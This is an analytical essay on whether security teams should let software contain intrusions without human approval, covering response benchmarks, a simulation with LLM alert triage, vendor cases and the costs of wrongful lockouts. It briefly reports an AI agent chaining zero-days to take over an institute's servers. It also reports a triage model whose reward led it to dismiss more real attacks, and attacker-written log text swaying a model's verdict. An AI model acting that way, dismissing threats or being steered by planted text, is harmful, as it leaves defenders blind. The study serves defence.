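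Figures on alerts hint at how large the gap could be. Badlani and Bansal cite a survey of 1,450 practitioners by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 2,992 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed. Any average time to acknowledge from those teams therefore describes mainly the alerts that someone addressed. Approval requests are much rarer and more urgent, so analysts presumably answer a far larger share of them.

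Drills usually make approval look quicker than it is. CrowdStrike suggests testing response times in exercises where one team attacks and another defends. These exercises help show whether the tools work, but the defenders often know that an exercise is under way, the right people are at their desks, and approving the isolation of a test machine takes little thought because nobody's work depends on it.

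An unannounced request in the middle of the night would be a more realistic test. SANS asks organisations checking their readiness whether a slow attack that started in the early hours of a Saturday would get anyone paged in its first hour. Approval latency starts only when someone is paged, so a SOC could take 59 minutes to page someone, get a decision one minute later and truthfully report an approval latency of one minute.

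### How much time the targets leave for approval

CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule allows ten minutes for an analyst's assessment and sixty for containment. CrowdStrike developed the rule with other organisations and said in 2021 that many companies used it as a performance target. Meyers told Columbus that CrowdStrike had also used it "to set the bar for ourselves".

The ten minutes cover assessment, not approval. If the analyst who assesses the attack can also authorise isolating the machine, approval might add no time, since the decision comes with the assessment. If the analyst has to find the server's owner first, the organisation could wait almost fifty minutes and still meet the sixty-minute limit. Both organisations count as equally successful under the rule.

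Customers have used the rule to compare managed security providers and negotiate service contracts. But a contract that requires an analyst's assessment within ten minutes does not cover how long the customer then takes to approve containment, so the provider can meet its target every time while intruders stay connected.

According to CrowdStrike, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US government body set up to advise on national cyber strategy, recommended that public companies record how fast they detect, investigate and remediate intrusions. Those records would be more useful for decisions about automatic containment if companies also had to log when they asked for approval and when they got it.

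The security company Sysdig has a much tighter target for attacks on cloud systems. When it launched the target, Sysdig (2023) allowed five seconds to detect an attack, five minutes to understand it and another five minutes to respond. Sysdig's *555 benchmark* explains that cloud attacks can go from entry to damage in ten minutes or less. A team that used all the time allowed would finish after ten minutes and five seconds, which is slightly too slow for these attacks. Sysdig's *Refreshing the 555 Benchmark for Cloud Detection and Response*, published in November 2026, revises the benchmark for AI-assisted attacks.

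Under the 2023 version, any approval and the containment must both fit into the last five minutes. The analyst in the 3:00 a.m. example took three times that long. Someone already at a screen might manage it, so meeting the benchmark depends more on staffing than on whether a human decides.

Some teams apparently beat it comfortably. Computer Weekly's *Sysdig* reports the company's finding that mature security teams start responding within 3.5 minutes on average. But Sysdig is promoting its own benchmark, and the figure covers only teams it considers mature. The figure also measures the time until a response starts, which may be hours before an intruder loses access, and doesn't show whether anyone had to approve the response. Unless people approved these responses, the figure isn't evidence of how quick approval can be.

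Managed SOCs are well placed to measure how much time approval adds, because some of their customers authorise containment in advance and others want to be asked each time. A provider could compare containment times for the two groups, but it would have to compare the same action at the same time of day. Some of the difference might still not come from approval, since customers who want to be asked may have more fragile systems, and an analyst would be right to take longer over those.

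### Twenty-eight hours at a Dutch institute

Detailed timings are available for a real attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run nonprofit that finds and reports security flaws in other people's systems. The attackers broke in on 21 September 2026. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* that they used two zero-days (flaws that the software's maker hadn't yet fixed) in the Zammad ticketing system.

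*AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent gained full control of a DIVD server within seconds, then stole data and moved on to other services. The website of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, confirms that AI agents were involved. The team published a first post three days after the break-in and a full disclosure on 25 November.

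Columbus reports that, by the institute's own timings, it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. If these periods ran consecutively, the attack lasted a little over 28 hours, and detection took about 1% of that time.

Very little of those 19 hours looks like approval latency, though an advocate of automatic containment could reasonably cite them as time lost waiting for people. The team was working out a containment plan, and its volunteers had to assemble in person. Columbus doesn't describe a finished recommendation that sat waiting for someone's consent. Once the team had a plan, containment took another nine hours because the attackers had reached several services. In the QNET incident, by contrast, Microsoft's software took 12 seconds to isolate one workstation once the command had started.

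Automatic containment might still have helped. If software had taken the ticketing server offline when the institute detected the attack, the intruders would have lost access to it almost a day sooner. The benefit would depend on what the agent had stolen in the first 19 minutes and whether it had moved to the other services by then. A volunteer with the authority to disconnect the server immediately could have done the same, if one was available.

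DIVD is a poor guide to how long approval takes in a staffed SOC, where someone watches the alerts, has tools for isolating machines and usually has some authority to use them. DIVD had 172 volunteers at the end of 2025, but they volunteer to find and report flaws elsewhere, and having that many doesn't mean one of them is on duty. The case is probably more informative about small organisations with no security staff on call, although most of those would lack the volunteers' expertise and might not have noticed the attack within 19 minutes.

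### Where the minutes go

Badlani and Bansal argue from experience that approval, or something close to it, is now the bottleneck. In the security programmes they have worked on, detection works and alerts arrive promptly, but nothing happens until a person decides what to do. But that wait includes triage and evidence gathering as well as approval. They cite research by Microsoft and the analyst firm Omdia finding that security teams use an average of 10.9 separate consoles. An analyst who spends twenty minutes moving between consoles is doing work the decision depends on, and removing the approval step wouldn't remove that work unless software did it instead.

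The networking company Cisco also says that mean time to respond depends mainly on how long analysts need to collect information, with analysis taking less time. In February 2026, Cisco ran an AI system at an event where the network was made up largely of devices Cisco didn't manage. The system produced 179 reports in a week and classified all but three as likely or definite false positives. Nearly all the work was therefore in ruling out attacks, and at most three reports would have led to a containment request. A fifteen-minute approval delay on each of three requests would add 45 minutes to the week's work, which matters only because an intruder may be active during that time.

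Some delays occur before any person is involved. Sagetap's *Replacing the Human in a SOC with AI Can't Beat Breakout Time* (2026) counts five steps between an event on a machine and an analyst looking at it. Software collects the data, forwards it, converts it to a standard format, matches it against detection rules and opens a case. Sagetap assumes each step takes five to ten minutes, so the alert is about half an hour old before triage begins. If a person then takes thirty minutes to triage it, the total is an hour. AI triage in ten minutes would reduce the total to forty minutes, which is still well over the average breakout time of 29 minutes.

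Sagetap's alternative is to skip most of those steps. Security software on laptops, in cloud services and in login systems can already recognise many attacks by itself, so its alerts could go straight to AI triage. Sagetap thinks the whole process, including the response, should then take twenty minutes or less. Adding the fifteen-minute approval from the 3:00 a.m. example to each of its estimates gives:

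| Arrangement | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Slow log delivery, human triage | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Slow log delivery, AI triage | 40 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Direct alerts, AI triage | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |

Removing approval lets an organisation beat the average breakout time only if it receives direct alerts. An organisation with slow log delivery would miss that time either way, so it should speed up its alerts before it argues about approval. The case for automatic containment is much stronger after that, because the fifteen-minute approval delay would then be almost half of the total time.

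These are rough estimates, and Sagetap, which markets its services to startups, gives no evidence for them. They don't apply everywhere. Microsoft's software at QNET selected the workstation for isolation 102 seconds after the first alerts, and a five-second detection target would make no sense if alerts always took half an hour to arrive. Organisations that rely on such software are already in the last row of the table, or better.

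The word "bottleneck" is also slightly misleading here. The steps of a containment response happen one after another, so saving fifteen minutes on any of them disconnects the intruder fifteen minutes sooner. In a factory, speeding up any machine except the slowest doesn't increase output. If an intruder were copying files throughout the response, even an organisation in the first row would lose fewer files by removing approval. Whether it should start there depends on the drawbacks of each change. Faster log delivery costs money but doesn't make the SOC more likely to cut off a healthy server, whereas removing approval might.

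### Making human review faster

An organisation might shorten the delay and still leave the decision to people if AI can help them review recommendations much faster. Bono's trial, in which analysts sorted suspicious emails, also measured speed. Badlani and Bansal report that analysts with the AI agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as those without it, and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate by the trial's measure.

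Putting malicious emails first can produce a gain like the 6.5 even if each decision takes as long as before. Suppose one email in ten is malicious and an analyst spends a minute on each email. In random order, the analyst finds one attack every ten minutes on average. If software puts the malicious emails first, the analyst finds one every minute. An approver who has just received one urgent request has nothing to sort, so gains of this kind wouldn't shorten approval latency much.

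The analysts with the agent also spent 53% more time on the emails that really were malicious. In a SOC, those cases are the most likely to lead to containment, so the trial is no evidence that AI help speeds up containment decisions. The agent may have slowed the analysts down, which isn't necessarily bad if they spent the extra time checking.

The analysts' overall time is more useful here. They needed only about fifty seconds per email, and even 53% more than that is under a minute and a half. An analyst on duty with the evidence already on the screen could perhaps approve the isolation of an ordinary laptop about as quickly, which would fit easily into Sysdig's last five minutes. Most of a fifteen-minute delay would then come from reaching the analyst and looking things up, and an organisation can shorten both while keeping a person in charge.

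Fifty seconds isn't much time for a harder decision, though. The analysts in the trial often accepted false alarms, and they didn't have to work out what a mistake would disrupt, which someone deciding whether to isolate a payment server must do. If the approver has to call the server's owner to find out, the delay depends on how soon the owner answers, and a faster AI summary won't shorten that wait.

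## What automatic containment gains and misses

Isolating machines automatically saves the minutes that human approval takes. Whether this makes an organisation safer also depends on how many attacks the software fails to contain and how many healthy machines it cuts off. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale tested human review and automatic containment against the same simulated attacks.

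### Three responses to 73 attacks

Canale modelled the simulated company's systems on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, but gave the company only 200 employees. The company's logs contain ordinary work, attacks, and legitimate activity that resembles an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. Canale scored a day and a half of activity, which included 73 attacks. Detection software combined weak signals into 114 alerts. A language model then classified each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review, with a confidence level.

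Canale compared three policies. Under the first, a person reviews every alert. Under the second, the software immediately isolates the target if the model classifies the alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closes alerts the model classifies as benign and sends the rest to a person. The third policy is the same as the second, but raises the confidence threshold for isolation to 0.95.

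| | Human review | Automatic (0.8) | Automatic (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 | – |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 min | 8.9 min | – |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 | – |
| Automatic isolations a day | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful isolations a day | – | 2 | 1.3 |

The automatic policy was about twenty minutes faster and needed far fewer reviews, but it contained only about half as many attacks. The detection software raised no alert for 34 of the 73 attacks, so neither policy could contain those.

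Canale doesn't state when the time to contain starts. It probably starts with the attack's first event, because the simulated software isolates a target as soon as the model classifies it as malicious. In that case, detection took most of the 8.9 minutes, and removing human approval can't shorten detection.

A rough comparison of the two policies is possible by assuming that the 17 attacks the software contained were among the 32 that people contained. The automatic policy then stopped 17 attacks twenty minutes sooner and let 15 others continue. Ignoring wrongful isolations and the cost of analysts' time, it is better only if an intruder does nearly as much damage in those twenty minutes as an uncontained intruder does in all the time after the first half hour. This might be true of ransomware that has started encrypting, but not of most slower attacks.

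### Closing alerts is a separate decision

The automatic policy contained fewer attacks mainly because it also let the model dismiss alerts. Over the day and a half, the software isolated about 24 targets and sent about nine alerts to a person, so the model must have closed the other 81 or so alerts. If it closes every alert about an attack, nobody looks at that attack or contains it.

Canale doesn't name the model behind these results, but the counts match Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the smaller of two Google models tested on the same alerts. In that test, flash-lite left no alert open for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, so the automatic policy could contain only the other 22.

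An organisation can automate containment without automating dismissal, or the other way round. Canale tested neither choice alone, but the counts give a rough idea of the daily workload under each:

| Arrangement | Isolated by software | Closed by the model | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of everything | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Automatic containment only | 16 | 0 | 60 |
| Automatic dismissal only | 0 | 54 | 22 |
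| Both | 16 | 54 | 6 |

With automatic containment only, a person would still see every alert that the software didn't act on. This arrangement would probably contain at least as many attacks as human review, and some much sooner. The two wrongful isolations a day would remain. Analysts would have only 16 fewer alerts to review each day, and no fewer if a person had to confirm or undo each isolation afterwards. Most of the saving in Canale's experiment came from dismissing alerts.

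The argument from attacker speed directly supports only automatic containment, because closing an alert doesn't disconnect an intruder. Automatically dismissing alerts might help indirectly, since analysts with fewer false alarms to read could reach real attacks sooner. But a SOC that buys an AI system to cope with its alerts is mostly buying dismissal, and evidence that intruders spread quickly doesn't show that dismissal is safe.

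*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a system that automates only the dismissal of alerts. The system closes any alert its model classifies as a false positive, and that alert may get no further human review. It sends alerts classified as real attacks to an analyst and isolates nothing itself. According to the model's instructions, missing an attack is substantially worse than escalating a harmless event.

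Training can weaken that caution. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack, 0.5 for sending a real attack to review, and 0 for sending a false alarm to review. For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing it and 0.5*p* for sending it to review. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, even for an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

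Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had never seen. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. The reward may explain the increase, but Canale treats this as a hypothesis, partly because a fivefold penalty for closing alerts about attacks gave mixed results.

Dismissal is much safer when fixed rules limit what the model may close. Canale recommends a design that sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close the others only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, this design detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of the 127 reached analysts whatever the model decided. The larger model, Gemini 4, missed none of the other 25, but it missed four in three further periods, so the first result was partly luck.

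The same design detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other attacks. Canale also found that text an attacker writes into the logs can sway the model's verdict. The response experiment didn't use this design, so it doesn't show how well automatic containment would work with the safer form of dismissal.

### Forty-nine attacks a day

Two of the 16 daily isolations were wrongful, or one in eight, but that share depends on the attack rate, and no real company of 200 people suffers 49 attacks a day. If the same company had one detectable attack a month and its legitimate work still triggered two isolations a day, about 60 of every 61 isolations would be wrongful. The daily number of wrongful isolations is therefore a better guide than their share of the total, although both come from an artificial world.

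The totals are also very small. Over the day and a half, the automatic policy made about three wrongful isolations and the stricter policy about two. The stricter policy's higher threshold prevented roughly one wrongful isolation and two correct ones, and another run could easily reverse that result. Canale counted isolations that hit the legitimate activity designed to resemble attacks, so other kinds of mistakes might add to the total.

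The human side of the comparison depends on assumptions. Canale drew the review delays from a distribution based on working hours instead of timing real analysts, so the 28.7 minutes partly reflects that choice. If the delays describe people at their desks, the wait at night would be longer. Canale also doesn't state an error rate for the reviewers, report how many healthy targets they isolated, or explain why they contained only 32 of the 39 detected attacks.

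Real reviewers make mistakes, as Bono's phishing trial showed. If Canale's reviewers were more accurate than real ones, the experiment overstates the advantage of human review.

In other respects the simulation favours the software, because every system keeps logs and the records linking people to their devices are complete. When Canale tried the detection methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with false alarms limited to 100 a day, the methods found the simulated attackers in those records only once. The records came from a single source, so they offer little to software that combines evidence from several systems.

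### Microsoft's confidence figures

Microsoft has results from real networks for automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender software. The feature combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. In a product post, Microsoft claims that the feature halts ransomware in three minutes on average and acts only when its confidence that an attack is under way exceeds 99.99%.

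Microsoft reports that its software halts an attack in three minutes on average, which is faster than someone who takes fifteen minutes to approve an isolation. But Microsoft doesn't state when the three minutes start, and the average presumably leaves out attacks that the software never halted. Microsoft also claims that customers' likelihood of having their files encrypted fell by 300%, which is impossible because a 100% fall would leave no risk. It may have meant that the risk fell to a third.

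The 99.99% figure is a threshold for acting. Like the scores from Roy and Singh's prototype, it isn't a measured error rate. A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its accuracy. Canale's small trained models output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, even when they closed real attacks, because their training examples had always used that number.

Flash-lite's stated confidence was hardly more informative. Canale assessed it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, which a model would get by answering 50% every time. Gemini 4 did somewhat better, with 0.18.

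Microsoft's current documentation gives its confidence figure a firmer basis. Microsoft defines confidence as the precision of its detectors (the share of their detections that are correct) and puts it at 99% or higher, based on production data. It first runs new detectors in an audit mode, where it can check them before wide release.

However, 99% and 99.99% are very different standards. According to the product post, Microsoft disrupts 35,000 incidents a month. A 1% error rate would mean 350 mistakes a month, while a 0.01% rate would mean three or four. Microsoft may have changed its definition or its standard, or become more cautious in describing them. A customer deciding whether to let the software act should plan for the 99% figure.

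Microsoft classifies detections as true or false using machine-learning outputs, correlated signals and expert judgement, so even a measured precision of 99% relies partly on a check that resembles the system being tested. A detector can also be right that an attack is under way while the software isolates a device the attacker never touched. Precision for containment should therefore measure the share of isolated devices and accounts that the attacker was using.

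Precision also doesn't measure missed attacks. Suppose 1,000 organisations come under attack and the software acts in 100 cases, 99 of them correctly. Its precision is 99%, but it has contained fewer than a tenth of the attacks. A very high confidence threshold makes misses more likely, so an organisation that sets one still needs people to handle the less certain cases.

Independent testing only partly supports Microsoft's claims. In a laboratory test, SecureIQLab (2024) gave Defender 100% for incident response and 100% for resistance to false positives, meaning it let harmless traffic and applications through, but only 81.25% for the accuracy of its attack investigations. That accuracy matters for containment because the software must analyze an attack correctly to choose the right devices.

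Microsoft also reports no false positives in MITRE's 2024 evaluation, but that result comes from a test of detection. MITRE's separate test of protection is closer to measuring whether the software can stop an attack, but Microsoft objected that the protection test didn't reflect realistic threats.

Neither result comes close to confirming 99.99% accuracy. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 containment decisions without a mistake. Confirming 99% would take about 300. The test would also have to include awkward cases from real companies, such as administrators running unusual commands during an outage.

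One of Microsoft's customer cases resembles a controlled comparison. In early 2024, attackers tried to encrypt about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers at a multinational organisation. Microsoft's software protected the user devices and another company's product protected the servers. According to Microsoft, its software acted within two minutes of recognising the attack and saved more than 2,000 devices in the first wave. In the second wave it saved over 99% of the user devices, while the attackers encrypted every server.

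The result for the user devices is impressive. But attackers reach servers and laptops in different ways and value them differently, and Microsoft doesn't describe how the organisation had configured the other product. The case also compares two companies' products rather than automatic containment with human approval. It would be strong evidence for the speed argument if the other product was waiting for someone's approval, but Microsoft doesn't claim that it was.

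Microsoft is extending automatic action to full device isolation, now in preview. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS warning that an attacker could, under certain conditions, use the feature against the organisation that relies on it.

### When the blocks expired

Automatic containment can work as designed and still fail to end an attack. *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (Kelly, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation where Darktrace's automatic response was active. The attackers belonged to World Leaks, a group that claims to steal data for extortion without encrypting it. They probably got in through a network security appliance in mid-October 2025. They began copying data out in November and sent more than 80 gigabytes to one cloud storage service in late December. In January 2026, they encrypted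 the organisation's data.

Darktrace's software blocked suspicious connections at first, which gave the organisation time to remove the intruders. The blocks then expired and the attack continued. The software applied more blocks later, but these didn't prevent the encryption either.

The software had acted without waiting for approval, so approval delay wasn't the problem here. The intruders stayed for about three months and nobody removed them. They had also set up several ways to reach the network from outside, so blocking one connection could leave others open. Kelly doesn't give the dates or length of the blocks, or describe what the security team did while the blocks were in force, so it's unclear whether a longer block would have stopped the attack or only postponed it.

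The case complicates the argument that automatic containment suits organisations with nobody on duty at night. Those organisations gain the most from an immediate block, but they are also the least likely to remove the intruder before the block expires. Microsoft's automatic isolation is time-limited too, so with either product someone still has to remove the intruder in time.

Darktrace draws a more favourable lesson from another attack in early 2026. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Evzona, 2026) reports that the company's software detected the intruders on the first day, as they scanned the network and extracted login credentials. By the third day they were spreading widely and apparently copying data out. On the fourth, they encrypted thousands of files. The customer had enabled automatic response but hadn't fully configured it on the affected devices.

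Evzona concludes that response time was the limiting factor and that a full deployment could have disrupted the attack early. It might have, but in the World Leaks case the attackers encrypted the data even though automatic response was active. As in Darktrace's earlier cases of unwatched alerts, a person could also have stopped the second attack, even if approval had taken several hours.

None of these vendor cases has a comparison group, so we can't know whether an analyst would have approved the successful automatic actions in time, or whether automatic containment would have stopped the attacks that succeeded without it. Darktrace deserves some credit for publishing a case in which its own blocks weren't enough.

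Microsoft may already have the records for a better comparison. When a detector runs in audit mode, the company can log which devices the detector would have contained and when, while the customer's staff respond as usual. It could then compare the damage in those attacks with that in similar attacks after it let the detector act. Attackers and customers would change between the two periods, so the comparison would be imperfect but would give a direct estimate of how much loss automatic containment prevents. Microsoft could also use the audit records to count how often the detector would have isolated a device that staff later found to be healthy.

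## What wrongful containment costs

The number of wrongful isolations doesn't measure the harm they do, because twenty minutes offline does far more harm for a payment server than for a laptop.

The most obvious harm is lost service, which lasts until someone notices the mistake and reverses it. Staff also spend time restoring the system, answering complaints and checking that the alarm was false. Suppliers, patients or customers may depend on the system too, and their losses don't appear in the organisation's accounts. A mistake may also lead the security team to switch off automatic containment, so the next real attack triggers no automatic response.

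### Laptops, login servers and production lines

Isolating a laptop by mistake does little harm because only one person depends on it, and that person can usually borrow another. Isolating the login server by mistake disrupts every employee who needs to sign in. These may include the administrators who would have to sign in to reverse the isolation, which could make the mistake slow to correct.

A hospital doctor may need a blood test result within minutes, so a short outage of the laboratory system could harm a patient even if staff restore everything an hour later. If a factory controller loses its network connection, the production line may stop with half-finished parts on it, and engineers may have to check the equipment before restarting it. BTW Media, writing about Jaguar Land Rover, points out that a security team can isolate a manufacturer's systems quickly, but restarting production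 also requires confidence in its data, logistics, payments and supply of parts.

Some of the harm from wrongful containment comes from cutting off more than necessary. In *Survivor*, Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2019) criticised systems that block a type of traffic for a whole machine because one program is misusing it. Their Linux prototype restores the compromised program to an earlier state and then removes only some of its privileges. For example, a web server that lost permission to write to the disk could no longer record its visitors, but it would still show them the website.

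Administrators must estimate in advance how disruptive losing each privilege would be and how harmful each kind of malicious behaviour is. The prototype weighs these estimates when it selects a response. If the alarm turned out to be false, the company would have lost some visitor records but kept its website running. The approach works only if the detection software can identify which program the intruder controls.

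### Microsoft's lockouts in April 2025

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its author couldn't sign in to Teams, Microsoft's chat software, on the morning of Saturday 19 April 2025. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, had flagged the account's credentials as leaked, and an automatic process had ended its sessions at 05:01 UTC. Many other organisations had the same problem.

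Microsoft told customers that on 18 April it had found some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, which should have held only information about the tokens. Although there was no known attacker, Microsoft cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which by itself would only have made people sign in again. But the procedure also generated false alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, which led Entra to block accounts.

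Microsoft said the logging problem affected "a small percentage of users" but didn't say how many people lost access. The figures in *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) come from forum posts and include a third of the accounts at one service provider and a batch of 20,000 alerts.

Each lockout was easy to reverse. The blogger got back in by resetting the password through a self-service page. Finding out what had happened took much longer. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) says that defenders spent hours of a holiday weekend investigating false alarms, resetting accounts and answering complaints, and that such rollouts undermine trust in automatic features. Field Effect sells a competing service, but its complaint is plausible because the alerts looked exactly like warnings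 of a real compromise.

Microsoft's explanation may have added to the work. The company said the false alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, but the author had been locked out a day earlier. Field Effect advised its readers to ignore alerts from those five hours and investigate any others. Anyone in the author's position who followed that advice would have investigated a false alarm.

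Requiring a person's approval might not have prevented the lockouts. The author suspected that the alert was false but changed the password anyway, because "you shouldn't take chances with passwords." An analyst reviewing one such alert would have had the same reason to approve the lockout, and no easy way to check Microsoft's warning. An analyst who received hundreds of requests within a few minutes might have become suspicious and stopped approving them, but a cap on lockouts per hour could also have stopped the lockouts.

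### Fifty-nine minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, had an outage on 6 February 2025 that began with an employee's mistake. The employee was handling a report of a phishing site stored on R2, Cloudflare's file storage service for websites and apps. The employee disabled the R2 Gateway, through which all customers reach their files, instead of the phishing site.

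Every request to R2 failed for 59 minutes. Cloudflare's video service also stopped working because it depends on R2. The stored files were safe, but Cloudflare lost up to 13.6% of the log data it should have delivered to R2 during the outage. Turning the gateway back on didn't recover those logs, so even an action reversible within an hour may do permanent damage.

Engineers spent about half the outage finding the mistake and the rest undoing it. The employee disabled the gateway at 08:12, and at 08:42 the on-call engineers worked out why R2 had failed. They tried to turn the gateway back on at 08:46, but their administrative tool relied on R2, so another team with deeper access had to do it. Service recovered at 09:13.

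Wrongful containment can look like an ordinary fault to the people running the affected system. If Cloudflare's engineers had received a message at 08:12 saying someone had just disabled the gateway, they might have saved most of the first half hour. An organisation could send such a message after every containment action, whether a person or software chose it.

The outage shows that involving a person doesn't reliably prevent a disastrous mistake. But this employee chose and carried out the action, whereas an approver checks one that someone or something else has proposed. Cloudflare evidently thinks a second check helps, because it decided to require another person's approval for disabling products in unusual cases. It also restricted the action to fewer, more senior staff.

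Cloudflare's other remedy was to block the action against accounts that run its own services. That would have prevented the outage whether the employee or a program had chosen the wrong target. Cloudflare already had a similar protection for its own web addresses but hadn't extended it to products.

Cloudflare plans to restrict actions beyond those its system recommends, which suggests that the employee may have gone beyond a recommendation. If so, software that carried out only the recommended action might have done better than the employee.

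Cloudflare also temporarily stopped its staff from disabling products through the tool they use to review abuse reports. This is the loss of trust described earlier, although it affected a manual control. Cloudflare still supported automation after the mistake, explaining in March 2025 that it had automated much of how it handles phishing reports because having investigators examine each one had become unsustainable.

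### When one mistake repeats

A detection rule that misclassifies one account may misclassify every similar account in the same minute. These correlated errors can do far more harm than the same number of separate ones. Human mistakes are usually separate, because an analyst who misjudges one account will probably judge the next one afresh.

Wrongful lockouts waste far more work time when they happen all at once, because employees have to queue for help. Suppose a help desk can unlock one account every three minutes. If software wrongly locks 1,000 accounts one at a time over several years, each employee waits three minutes and the company loses 50 hours of work in total. If it locks all 1,000 at once, the last employee waits 50 hours, the average wait is about 25, and the company loses around 25,000 hours, 500 times as many. Self-service password reset, as in the Entra case, would remove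 most of the queue.

An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are spread across many customers or concentrated at one. Microsoft's 99% precision would allow 350 mistakes a month, which could mean one wrongly isolated device at each of 350 customers or 350 devices at a single customer. A trial run may also miss the risk of concentrated failures, because a rule can work perfectly for months and then fail everywhere when something it relies on changes, as in the lockout Kang and colleagues imagine.

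Correlated mistakes are easier to notice, though. Administrators could tell something was wrong with Entra because so many others were reporting the same problem. If software wrongly locks a single account, the help desk may reset the password without asking why, and the mistake may never appear in any statistics.

People can make correlated mistakes too. Ten analysts who read the same misleading summary may all make the same error when approving actions. One wrong choice can also affect every customer if the action is broad enough, as happened at Cloudflare. Requiring approval therefore protects against correlated error mainly when approvers have independent information and each approval covers only a few systems.

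In July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed its customers' computers. The outage often comes up in discussions of wrongful containment, but it wasn't an example of it because nobody had decided to cut those computers off. Kang and colleagues make the same distinction. The outage shows how widely an error in security software can spread, but requiring human approval for containment wouldn't have prevented it.

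### Containment that an attacker wants

An attacker who can't break into a system may still be able to make it look compromised, so that the defenders cut it off themselves. For example, Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* describes how attackers who repeatedly guess passwords can cause Entra to lock the accounts they target. The lockouts are a side effect for attackers who want to get in, but they might be enough for someone who only wanted to disrupt the company.

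Elastic's rule checks every fifteen minutes for an unusually large number of lockouts. It helps defenders recognise what is happening, but only after the employees have lost access.

The danger is greater when software is allowed to isolate more valuable systems. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, which would stop an attacker from using the feature against them. It recommends against doing so because exclusions leave those systems less protected from real attacks. For each important server, a company has to decide whether it is more worried about an attacker triggering containment or about an attack that containment might stop.

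An approver may help if they can see that the evidence is thin or that isolating the server would benefit the attacker. But an attacker who fools the software with planted evidence may fool the approver too. An approver offers better protection if they can check with the server's owner or look at records the attacker couldn't alter.

### Co-op's three levels of containment

Two British companies shut down many of their own systems during cyberattacks in 2025. Their losses show how expensive drastic containment can be even when the attack is real.

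The retailer Co-op's technology chief, Rob Elsey, gave MPs a detailed account, recorded in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *UK economic security* (2025). Attackers had impersonated an employee and persuaded staff to reset the employee's account. They began misusing it about an hour later, on Friday 25 April. Co-op then cut off progressively more of its network:

| When | What Co-op cut off | Effect on the business |
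|---|---|---|
| Friday, within minutes | One employee's account, automatically | None mentioned |
| Sunday | Remote access | Some staff couldn't work remotely |
| Late the following week | All communication in one zone of the network | About two weeks of fallback procedures |

Co-op took the last step after finding software on its network that was trying to contact the attackers. The attackers had reached several of the servers that control the network, so Co-op kept the zone closed while it rebuilt about 40 systems. Payments and online shopping continued because they ran in separate zones.

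Depots had to process orders by hand, and the legal services business stopped taking new clients. The independent co-operative societies that Co-op supplies suffered too, though the attackers hadn't touched their systems. Co-op also had to decide which shops to supply first, because customers on some Scottish islands can't simply go to another retailer.

Co-op (2026) estimates that its protective action reduced revenue by £285 million and profit by £107 million. Lost margin made up £86 million of the lost profit, about four times the £21 million in one-off costs. The revenue figure is much larger than the real loss because Co-op didn't have to pay for goods it didn't sell. But some customers had changed their shopping habits by the time the shelves were full again, and Co-op lists that effect separately from the direct impact.

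Co-op's shutdown was probably worth it. According to the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*, people claiming responsibility for the attack said Co-op had disconnected its systems before they could deploy ransomware. They also claimed to have attacked Marks & Spencer, whose systems they had compromised more thoroughly and whose website still couldn't take orders nearly three weeks later. The two retailers are different businesses, so the comparison is rough.

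The automatic step was the narrowest of Co-op's three containment steps. People chose the expensive one almost a week into the attack, so waiting fifteen minutes for approval would have added very little to the loss. Co-op's experience supports automatic action on single accounts much more strongly than automatic closure of a whole zone.

### Five weeks at Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover's (JLR) *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) described "proactively shutting down our systems" and severe disruption to production and sales. Its later financial report, JLR (2025), specifies that the company's first action was to shut down all systems worldwide. Manufacturing restarted in phases from 8 October, about five weeks after JLR announced the attack.

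JLR recorded £196 million of costs from the incident in that quarter and, according to JLR (2026), another £64 million in the next. Neither figure includes the profit JLR lost on cars it didn't build. The £485 million overall loss that TechRadar cited includes the effects of US tariffs and the retirement of old Jaguar models, but excludes the £196 million, because JLR calculated that loss before exceptional items.

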